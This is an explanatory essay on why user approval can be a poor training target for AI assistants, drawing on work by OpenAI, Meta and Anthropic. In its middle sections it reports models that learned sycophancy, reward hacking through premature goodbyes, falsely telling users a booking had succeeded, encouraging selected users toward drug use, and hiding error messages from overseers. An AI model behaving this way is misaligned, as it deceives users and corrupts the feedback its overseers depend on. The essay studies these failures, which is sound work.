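# Where user approval is the wrong training target for AI assistants

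## What does it mean to train an assistant on user approval?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI are large language models, programs that write text in reply to what a person types. Companies build them in two stages. During pre-training, a company adjusts the model until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a very large body of writing. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions plainly or decline dangerous requests. Post-training teaches it to do both, and this requires a person or a program to judge which answers are good.

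*User approval* means a positive judgement of an answer, given by the person using the assistant at or near the time of the answer. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Meta AI lets people press on a reply and attach a heart. This approval costs almost nothing to collect, and it comes from the people the product is for. But how much users like an answer can differ from how well it serves them, and for some questions the difference is large enough to matter.

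### From base model to assistant

Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a company trains the base model to imitate a broad set of good responses written by people or by existing models. Reinforcement learning comes next, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it works for ChatGPT. The model receives a prompt and writes responses, OpenAI rates them with a set of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

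Training an assistant on user approval takes far more ratings than people can give. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training runs at Meta of about 10,000 steps, with 128 examples in each step. So companies collect a limited number of human judgements, train a second model, called the *reward model*, to predict them, and use the predictions instead. The reward model gives each answer one number, and companies can then train the assistant on those numbers without anyone reading the answers.

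How a company trains the reward model depends on the form the judgements take. Where a judge has compared two answers to the same prompt, the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes its name from two statisticians who published the underlying model in 1952. (A loss is a measure of error that training drives down.) Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's social chatbots, give it as

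$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_c$ is the answer the judge chose, $y_r$ is the answer the judge rejected, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 when the chosen answer scores two points lower.

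A thumb or a heart has a different form, since the user saw a single answer and either reacted or did not. For these Nie and colleagues use a binary loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[s \log \sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\big]$$

The label $s$ is 1 if the reaction occurred and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma(u(x,y))$ is the predicted probability of the reaction. The loss is small when this probability is close to $s$.

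In the pairwise formula, both answers reply to the same prompt, so anything that depends only on the prompt cancels in the subtraction. The binary formula for single reactions has no subtraction, so the prompt's effects remain. Han and colleagues found hearts on only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. A classifier can presumably predict hearts to some extent from the type of conversation alone, regardless of the answer's quality. The researchers also labelled every message without a heart as 0, which gave the same label to an answer the user hated and one the user found excellent but didn't react to. To have enough positive cases to learn from, they raised the share of hearts to 10% in a training set of one million examples.

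Besides reinforcement learning, Nie and colleagues use the resulting score for rejection sampling. They generate several answers to a real user's prompt, score them, and add the best one to the supervised examples for the next version if it clears a threshold. Approval can also shape a model without a reward model. Before a release, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their usage patterns. A company that ships whichever candidate its users rate higher is selecting for approval, even if it never uses a thumbs-up as a reward.

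### Whose judgement counts

"Human feedback" can come from several kinds of judge, and the arguments for and against training on approval depend a good deal on which kind a company means.

The traditional choice is *annotator preference*, in which a paid rater chooses between two answers while following written guidelines. Such preferences were the primary reward for Meta's social chatbots, and according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5, the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Han and colleagues object that annotators stand in for the researchers who wrote the guidelines, and may not share the priorities of everyday users. That is true, but guidelines can also require raters to look up facts that users would take on trust. Nie and colleagues, however, had their annotators rank pairs of responses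 by how *engaging* they were, so even a trained professional's preference does not guarantee that anyone checked for accuracy.

Explicit user ratings come from the person who asked. OpenAI used thumbs data as an additional reward in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. Han and colleagues trained Meta's assistant partly on predicted heart reactions from users. The team behind Meta's social chatbots built predictors for several user signals, including hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written comments, but found the data noisy even after extensive filtering. It used only two signals, thumbs-up and whether the user carried on chatting, to pick supervised examples instead of as a direct reward. In its model summaries, Anthropic (2026) lists user data from feedback or bug reports among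 the possible training material for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but does not state that ratings serve as a reward.

Another signal is *engagement*, meaning behaviour such as clicks, replies, time spent and return visits, which companies read as a sign of what people want. Nie and colleagues counted a user as continuing if another message followed within ten minutes. They judged whole models over a week by breadth (the average share of periods in which a user was active at all) and depth (the average amount of activity among those who were active). In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is still engagement, measured over a longer period.

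Turning a user's behaviour into a score requires a judgement about what the behaviour means. *WildReward* (2026) attempts to build a reward model from the messages users send after an answer. Under its grading instructions, a follow-up that builds on the answer with evident enthusiasm counts as positive, while "Okay, next question" counts as neutral. If the message is unclear, the grader may mark the answer up or down on its quality instead, in which case the score no longer comes from the user.

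Han and colleagues compared explicit ratings with users' later behaviour. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Han and colleagues took this as support for hearts as a proxy for satisfaction. It is some support, but people also come back to things that do them no good, so a correlation between hearts and continued use can't show whether either tracks benefit.

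The remaining judge is another AI model, working from written principles. *Claude's new constitution* traces Anthropic's approach to Constitutional AI, a technique the company has used since 2023. It explains that Claude uses the constitution, the company's statement of values, to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, that can train later models. Anthropic says on its alignment blog that the rest of the training uses documents that fit the constitution, supervised examples of good answers to difficult questions, and varied reinforcement learning environments. People still decide what counts as good, but they do it when they write the principles, away from any particular conversation and the user's mood.

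### One reward among several

No company in these accounts trains on approval alone. OpenAI says its reward signals try to capture correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules and whether users like the answers. Han and colleagues combined rewards for helpfulness and safety, both learned from expert annotators, at weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and then tried the heart predictor at weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the training of reasoning models as a shift from subjective preference to outcomes that a machine can verify, such as a correct final answer, a passed unit test or a proof that a checker accepts. That works well for code and mathematics, but no machine can verify the answer to a personal question such as whether someone should leave their husband.

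Even a small weight on approval may affect a model's answers outside the casual conversations where most of the heart reactions come from. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Staff traced the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward scored answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, yet during training the use of creature words grew at nearly the same relative rate with it switched off. The habit probably spread partly because the company reused model-written answers as supervised examples. Flattery and false reassurance may not spread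 in exactly the same way, but a company that gathers hearts from companionship chats cannot assume that they won't affect answers about chest pain.

### Approval and interest

Approval should be judged against the *user's interest*, meaning what makes the user's life go better by standards they would accept with full information and time to reflect. This definition leaves the choice of standards to the user rather than the company. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have, similarly distinguishes helpfulness from "pleasing the user". It calls for attention to a person's long-term flourishing and accepts reliance on the assistant where the person "would endorse" it on reflection. Its example is someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. Teaching that person to program anyway would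 serve someone else's idea of what is good for them.

Suppose a man who has lost his job asks an assistant whether he can still appeal against the dismissal. The assistant correctly tells him that the deadline passed last week, and he presses thumbs-down because the exchange made him miserable. Another man in the same position gets a warm but mistaken answer that his case sounds strong, and he presses thumbs-up. He asked because he did not know the rule, so he could not tell that the answer was wrong. He will find out when the tribunal turns him away, but by then he is unlikely to go back and change his rating. A reward model trained on both ratings gets one example in favour of the false answer and one against the true answer.

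Han and colleagues noticed that their model for predicting users' heart reactions sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, because users seldom react warmly when an assistant declines a request. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only marginally, so they left the data largely as it was and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the problem. In these cases, refusing may protect a third party who never sees the conversation and can't give feedback on it.

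The companies know that what users approve of can differ from what helps them. In its August 2025 post on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI reported that it had changed how it uses feedback, without giving details, and that it was working on better ways to measure whether answers prove useful in the long run, beyond how much people enjoy them at the time. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, revises OpenAI's behavioural rules and puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. These are aims, though, and training depends on what someone has managed to measure, which is easy for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

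Training an assistant on user approval does no harm for many requests. Someone who wants a limerick for a colleague's leaving card can tell at once whether it is any good, and no expert is better placed to judge. A general verdict for or against user approval would therefore be of little use. Developers need to know for which requests approval should carry little or no weight, and what should replace it. Choosing the replacement is harder, because every substitute, whether an expert, a written principle or the user's own later opinion, also requires somebody to decide what a good answer is.

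## What happened when companies trained assistants on their users' ratings?

OpenAI and Meta have both published accounts of training on user approval, and both describe unwanted behaviour. Anthropic has instead published an analysis of which conversations with its assistant received good ratings from users. Earlier research had given all three companies some reason to expect problems.

### Warnings from 2023 and 2024

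*Sycophancy* means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for it. The assistants gave a poem or an argument more praise when the user said they liked it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised, and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

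To find out whether human judgements encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful answer of each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and then fitted a model of the workers' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

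Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they don't differ. The fitted weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature influenced the workers' choices, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature moved the probability by more than about six percentage points. Workers were also more likely to choose the more truthful answer. Training on these choices therefore rewards an assistant both for being right and for agreeing with the user, which conflict only when the user is wrong. This may be why some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased as the researchers selected more strongly for answers that Claude 2's preference model (a reward model trained on choices between answers) scored highly.

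Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked what would happen if the ratings came from users rather than paid annotators. They point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk. A model can therefore learn to please different users in different ways.

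The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards the answers with a thumbs-up and away from those with a thumbs-down. In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

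In another setting, users brought personal problems to a therapist-like chatbot. The researchers made 2% of these users "gameable", meaning they would reward encouragement to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs. The trained model encouraged those users and gave the other 98% sensible advice. It used background information in the conversation to distinguish the two groups. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no worse than before training, presumably because the tests included nobody who resembled the 2%.

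Williams and colleagues found the problem harder to fix than they had expected. Mixing safety examples into the training data made little difference, even when those examples made up three quarters of it. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training worked somewhat better, but it backfired in the booking setting. The assistant lied less but began talking users out of the trip instead, which the second model was less likely to catch.

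This study used simulated users, and the researchers designed some of them to be susceptible, so we can't use it to estimate how many real users would reward harmful encouragement. It does show that a model can learn to identify such users even when they are few, and that an average over all users could hide the damage.

### ChatGPT in April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory (what ChatGPT keeps about a user from earlier conversations), and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

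This could happen when a company adds rewards together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer two points above the honest one. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.3, it adds only 0.6 points to the flattering answer's side, so the honest answer still has the higher total. At a weight of 0.6, it adds 1.2 points, and the flattering answer has the higher total. The company can end up rewarding flattery without meaning to, even though the primary reward hasn't changed.

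The new model did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it while others kept the old version. Some of the expert testers who try each model before release reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but its required pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the users' ratings over the testers' impressions.

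The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to limit this behaviour. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

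This is weaker evidence against thumbs ratings than people sometimes claim. Several things changed at once, and OpenAI diagnosed the cause afterward, without reporting a comparison between versions trained with and without the ratings. OpenAI also calls the signal "often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI used user approval twice, first as a reward in training and then as a test of the finished model when deciding whether to launch it. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more, and an A/B test that counts their ratings will show an improvement. The A/B test therefore could not have exposed a fault in the reward, but the testers could, because they were checking whether the model behaved as OpenAI had said it should.

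OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results are good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and might let volunteers try some models earlier. One of the larger lessons it drew was that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less often a year earlier.

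### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is better evidence, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of the same model that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted hearts. They randomly assigned Meta AI users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. In the table, the helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, and a wrongful refusal is a refusal of a harmless request.

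| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Wrongful refusals | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% rise means roughly 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from under 1% to about 19%, and it is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one person may have sent many of them.

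Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward model's score don't mean much because the zero point is arbitrary. If the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.25 means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer to the most heart-trained model's answer about 56% of the time, which is a real but modest loss. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both heart-trained models, though part of that rise could be noise.

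The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some of this gain is probably real, since a person who wants cheerful company is a good judge of whether they are getting it.

The model also learned to say goodbye before conversations had ended, which is harder to defend. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The model answered one user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. When another user repeatedly typed gibberish, it said goodbye after each message. "Bye! Sending Love!" became the researchers' standard example of *reward hacking*, where a model raises its score by exploiting a quirk in how the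 score works.

The paper reports visible reward hacking only in the model trained with a weight of 0.3 on hearts, because only that model said goodbye repeatedly. But the model with a weight of 0.1 had the same fault in a milder, less noticeable form. The share of its replies containing "bye" was nearly triple the baseline's, and both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

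This happened even though the reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier models, its predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta then saw among real users. Yet the same reward model was bad at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Users give hearts to facts only when they perceive them as correct, and they will also give hearts to wrong answers that sound right. More data would improve the prediction without changing what people react to. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only for answers that already score well on helpfulness, which should stop most of the misplaced goodbyes. It would do less to prevent false answers that annotators also like.

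### Why Meta's chatbot team kept thumbs out of reinforcement learning

Nie and colleagues, the team behind Meta's social chatbots, judged their user-signal models unsuitable as a direct reward. These models predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, their results mostly matched those of the team's main reward model on which chatbot was better, but the team listed four biases that a chatbot could exploit.

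When a request is vague, a good assistant may ask a question before answering. Users tend to ignore the question and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows, even if the question made that answer good. The reward model therefore learns to score long, immediate answers above clarifying questions. This matters well beyond social chat. For example, a doctor who prescribes before asking about allergies gives a quicker and more concrete answer, but could harm the patient.

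Like hearts, thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, when people exchange thanks and good wishes. Nie and colleagues believe this reproduces the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The ratio of positive to negative labels also varies widely between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. As with hearts, a reward model can then predict ratings from the type of conversation rather than the quality of the answer.

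The fourth bias is the user's existing mood. A user who was already delighted three messages ago is likely to give the latest reply a thumbs-up whatever it contains. Nie and colleagues found that their reward models gave too much weight to such earlier signs of satisfaction and too little to the reply itself.

They also cite the failure of their chatbot's twelfth version, released in November 2024, as a reason for caution. Version 11 had raised engagement breadth (how often users were active) by 4.5% and depth (how much active users did) by 18.2%. Version 12 left breadth unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%. Yet on conversations from real users, the reward model had scored version 12's answer higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, the highest figure for any version. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%.

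This is a case of *overoptimisation*, which means optimising a proxy measure so hard that what it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had overfitted to the user conversations used to train the reward model. The failure shows that any learned reward can fail when optimised too hard. It is poor evidence against thumbs in particular, because the main reward came from annotators and they don't report having trained version 12 directly on thumbs. They treated the failure as a further reason to use the thumbs-up and continuation predictors only for picking supervised examples, which limits how much a biased score can affect the chatbot.

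Afterwards they set a rule that a new version should win less than 65% of the reward model's comparisons, and ideally about 60%. They write that later versions followed this rule, but in their own results version 14 won 68.1%. It was still among the most successful versions, with breadth up 8.8% and depth up 11.2%. The gap between the two sets of conversations looks like a better warning sign. It was 27 percentage points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11.

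The team wanted engagement, not to protect users from flattery. It found thumbs ratings too easy to exploit even for increasing engagement, which is a much less demanding goal than serving users' interests.

### What Claude's users gave a thumbs-up

These accounts contain little evidence about whether the answers users liked harmed them. Mrinank Sharma, who also led the 2023 work on sycophancy, and his colleagues come closer to that question in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could leave a person less able to run their own life, and they distinguish three risks. A conversation may distort the user's beliefs about reality, as when the assistant confirms their suspicion that the neighbours are spying on them. It may replace the user's value judgements, as when the assistant declares a partner "toxic" and tells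 the user to leave. Or it may take over actions that ought to express the user's own values, as when the assistant writes a series of romantic messages that the user sends word for word.

In a sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. The researchers also ran the same automated classifier on more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and compared the thumbs-up rate in the flagged conversations with the overall rate.

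For all three risks, conversations rated moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it isn't only because people give kinder ratings when they talk about relationships than when they debug code.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. When users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that was not theirs, approval fell well below the baseline. In the larger sample, people who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to write things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". But conversations in which a user appeared to have adopted a false belief got more thumbs-up than average. Some users in the larger sample had ended relationships or prepared public announcements based on such beliefs, and most of them went on believing, so they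 had no reason to mark down the conversations that had confirmed their beliefs.

The contrast between these groups is less informative than it seems, because the lower ratings partly result from how the researchers found the cases. The classifier often identified a harmful action by the user's expressions of regret, and a person expressing regret is less likely to press thumbs-up. The comparison does suggest that ratings can reflect harm once a user recognises it, and that ratings given earlier usually won't.

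Another limit is that users rated whole conversations, so nobody can tell which answer a thumbs-up was for. Nobody rated an alternative answer either, and a more careful reply to the same person might have scored just as well or better. Finding out requires a controlled experiment, like those researchers have run on flattering personal advice. Users also choose when to leave a rating, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Finally, the labels describe only a risk, so a user in a labeled conversation may have had an excellent reason to press thumbs-up, such as getting good help with a difficult message to their sister.

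Sharma and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, but they did test whether a preference model of the sort used in training also favoured disempowering replies. From 3,600 artificial conversations, they picked the 360 most likely to draw such a reply, for example a flat verdict on a moral question that the user ought to think through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies for each, and a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness chose the best from a growing number of them. The share of disempowering replies among those chosen stayed roughly level as the number of options grew, whereas it should have risen if the preference model favoured them or fallen if it disfavoured them.

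Broader training criteria seem to remove most of the bias in raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without creating the opposite bias. The comparison is rough because the ratings came from real conversations, while the 360 prompts were artificial and chosen to provoke bad replies. The model that graded the replies was also inconsistent, sometimes labeling identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

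### What user feedback can still teach a model

The strongest evidence in favour of user feedback comes from what people write after a bad answer. A developer can learn from a thumbs-down only that the answer fell short, but a follow-up request to label a chart's y-axis also shows how to fix it.

Attempts to train on feedback in users' messages had mixed results in 2025. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took 20,000 conversations in which users had shown dissatisfaction and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write better answers. They gave it the user's complaint in one condition and only the original request in the other. They fine-tuned two small models on each set of answers.

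On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, the complaints mostly helped. With conversations from the public WildChat collection, the model Vicuna-7B scored 6.38 without the complaints and 6.86 with them. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, the complaints lowered scores. Vicuna fell from 28.0 to 23.4, and the other model, Mistral-7B, fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that complaints teach a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which hurts when the instructions are already precise.

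Praise was even less useful. It was rare, and in one of the two collections many of the prompts that led to it were attempts at jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules), so users were praising the model for harmful answers. Training towards praised answers and away from criticised ones gave no consistent benefit.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lay partly with the AI models that researchers usually use to judge which of two answers is better. These models may miss the problem the user complained about. To test this, they took good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly in programming and mathematics, and planted errors in them. In one example, they removed the final condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so that it would have deleted every account.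 They then asked models to improve the faulty answers, with and without a simulated user's explanation of what to fix.

Gemini 3 Flash, the larger of the two models tested, repaired 95.6% of the errors with the feedback and 86.3% without it. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, repaired 77.9% with the feedback and 42.7% without it. The benefit was similar on real user complaints, at 89% with feedback and 70% without for the larger model, and 53% and 26% for the smaller.

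The researchers then selected the cases where only the answer written with feedback had solved the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answer was better. For the larger model's answers, it chose correctly in 54.6% of the planted cases and 34% of the real ones. It tended to favor improvements in style. AI judges had the most trouble with errors that a capable model could not fix without help, which were also the errors where feedback was most useful.

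This could explain some of the disappointing results of 2025, but probably not all of them. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge on both benchmarks, and it scored the complaint-trained models higher on one and lower on the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train on the feedback. They gave it to a model while it revised its answer, although they expect the benefit to carry over to training. Their results are less reliable for real users than for planted errors, because their automatic check of whether a problem had been solved agreed only weakly with a human annotator.

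They also filtered their feedback heavily, so it was far from raw approval. They discarded all praise, then used a model to remove complaints that reflected one person's taste, such as one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later mentioned wanting it vegan. Slightly under half of the complaints remained, and most of those pointed out something that any user would want fixed.

Even minimal feedback helped somewhat. When the simulated user said only that the answer was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, the smaller model fixed 59.5% of the errors in a subset of the questions, compared with 49.2% without feedback. But the researchers had planted the errors themselves, so the complaint was always justified. A real thumbs-down may come from someone who disliked a correct answer, like the man who was told he had missed the deadline for his appeal.

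## When does a rating stop tracking the rater's interest?

The man who marked down a correct answer about his appeal didn't know the law, so he rated how the exchange felt. Training on human feedback assumes that raters recognise good performance, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists among the method's strong assumptions. This assumption usually holds for a limerick. Five conditions make ratings a poor guide to what an assistant should do, and some domains meet far more of them than others.

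### The user cannot check the answer

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. Shoppers can inspect *search goods*, such as clothes, before they pay. They learn the quality of *experience goods*, such as wine, only by using them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them. Car repairs are the usual example. The customer can tell whether the repair fixed the car but not whether all of it was necessary (Chiu and Karni, 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*).

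An assistant's answers differ in when, if ever, the user can judge them. A user can judge a limerick as soon as they read it, and a recipe once they have cooked and eaten the dish. But a tenant who asks whether a lease clause is enforceable may never learn whether the answer was right if no dispute arises.

Sellers can exploit this ignorance. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The gap may also reflect differences in health or attitudes to surgery. An assistant doesn't earn more by recommending a bigger repair, but training on ratings rewards it for giving whichever answer looks best to someone who can't check it.

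Users may even give a good rating to an answer they doubt. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that satisfaction and perceived accuracy are separate judgements, and suggests that people may prefer a definite answer to a refusal while knowing the answer could be wrong.

The problem grows when an assistant does work out of the user's sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when people rate an AI after seeing only part of what it did. In simplified notation, $s$ is what actually happened, $O(s)$ is what the person saw, $B$ is their belief about what happened given what they saw, and $G$ is the true value of the outcome. The person rates the work by the value they expect:

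$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

Training on these ratings maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$, which measures how good the work looks, instead of $G$. In one example, an agent that can suppress error messages installs software for a user who sees only a log. If the user isn't suspicious enough of a log without errors, the agent learns to hide its failures. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Too much suspicion causes a different fault. If a successful installation normally leaves no message and the user takes silence to mean that the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to print long logs that the user doesn't want. This is *overjustification*, where the agent gives up some real value to make a better impression.

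Lang and colleagues prove that one of these faults must appear whenever the wrong behaviour gets higher ratings, provided that events fully determine what the user sees. They also show that knowing the user's beliefs exactly may not solve the problem. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so no number of ratings can reveal how much the user would mind the suppression. In four small simulations, standard training never found the best behaviour. A learner that knew the user's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

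### The result comes after the rating

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to reseal a shower, likes the clear instructions and presses thumbs-up. In spring they find damp in the wall and learn that the advice was bad, but by then the rating is already in the training data.

The usual mathematics of preference learning also assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour only by what happened in it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out that this ignores what might happen afterwards. A delay between the rating and the result matters less when the user can predict the result, as an experienced cook can when reading a recipe. Otherwise a developer has to wait for the result and ask again, or use some other form of hindsight rating.

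### The answer bears on the user's self-image

People who ask about their own opinions have something at stake besides the answer. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told one version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, and another to agree even if that meant sacrificing accuracy. A baseline version had no such instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to prioritize accuracy ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the most agreeable version.

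Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, the accurate version averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the most agreeable version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the baseline. Making the assistant more agreeable than the baseline brought no significant gain, perhaps because the baseline already agreed with people so often.

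Naveed and Fain's study shows that an assistant can lose approval by behaving in a way that makes it more reliable on other questions, but it doesn't show that people prefer falsehoods. Participants discussed questions that had no single right answer, and the researchers measured accuracy on different questions. The instructions to the assistant changed both its warmth and its willingness to disagree, so participants may have minded its manner more than the disagreement.

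### Momentary wants differ from considered ones

A guest who finishes a bowl of crisps may not want the host to refill it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to argue that behaviour can be a poor guide to what people want. Their model divides a person into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones.

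The person looks through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Each item has an average value $\bar v$ to system 2 until it has had enough, and each costs $W$, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability $q$. But with probability $p$, system 1 moves the person on to the next item regardless. If the person visits at all, the expected benefit $S$ and the expected number of items $T$ are

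$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that system 2 wants, and the second covers the part that continues only because of system 1. With $W = 1$, $\bar v = 1.5$, $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0$, the person looks at five items and gains 2.5. If the platform makes its content more compulsive, so that $p = 0.5$, the visit grows to six items but the gain falls to 1.5. At $p \approx 0.71$ the visit lasts 7.5 items and the gain is zero, and at any higher $p$ the person stops visiting.

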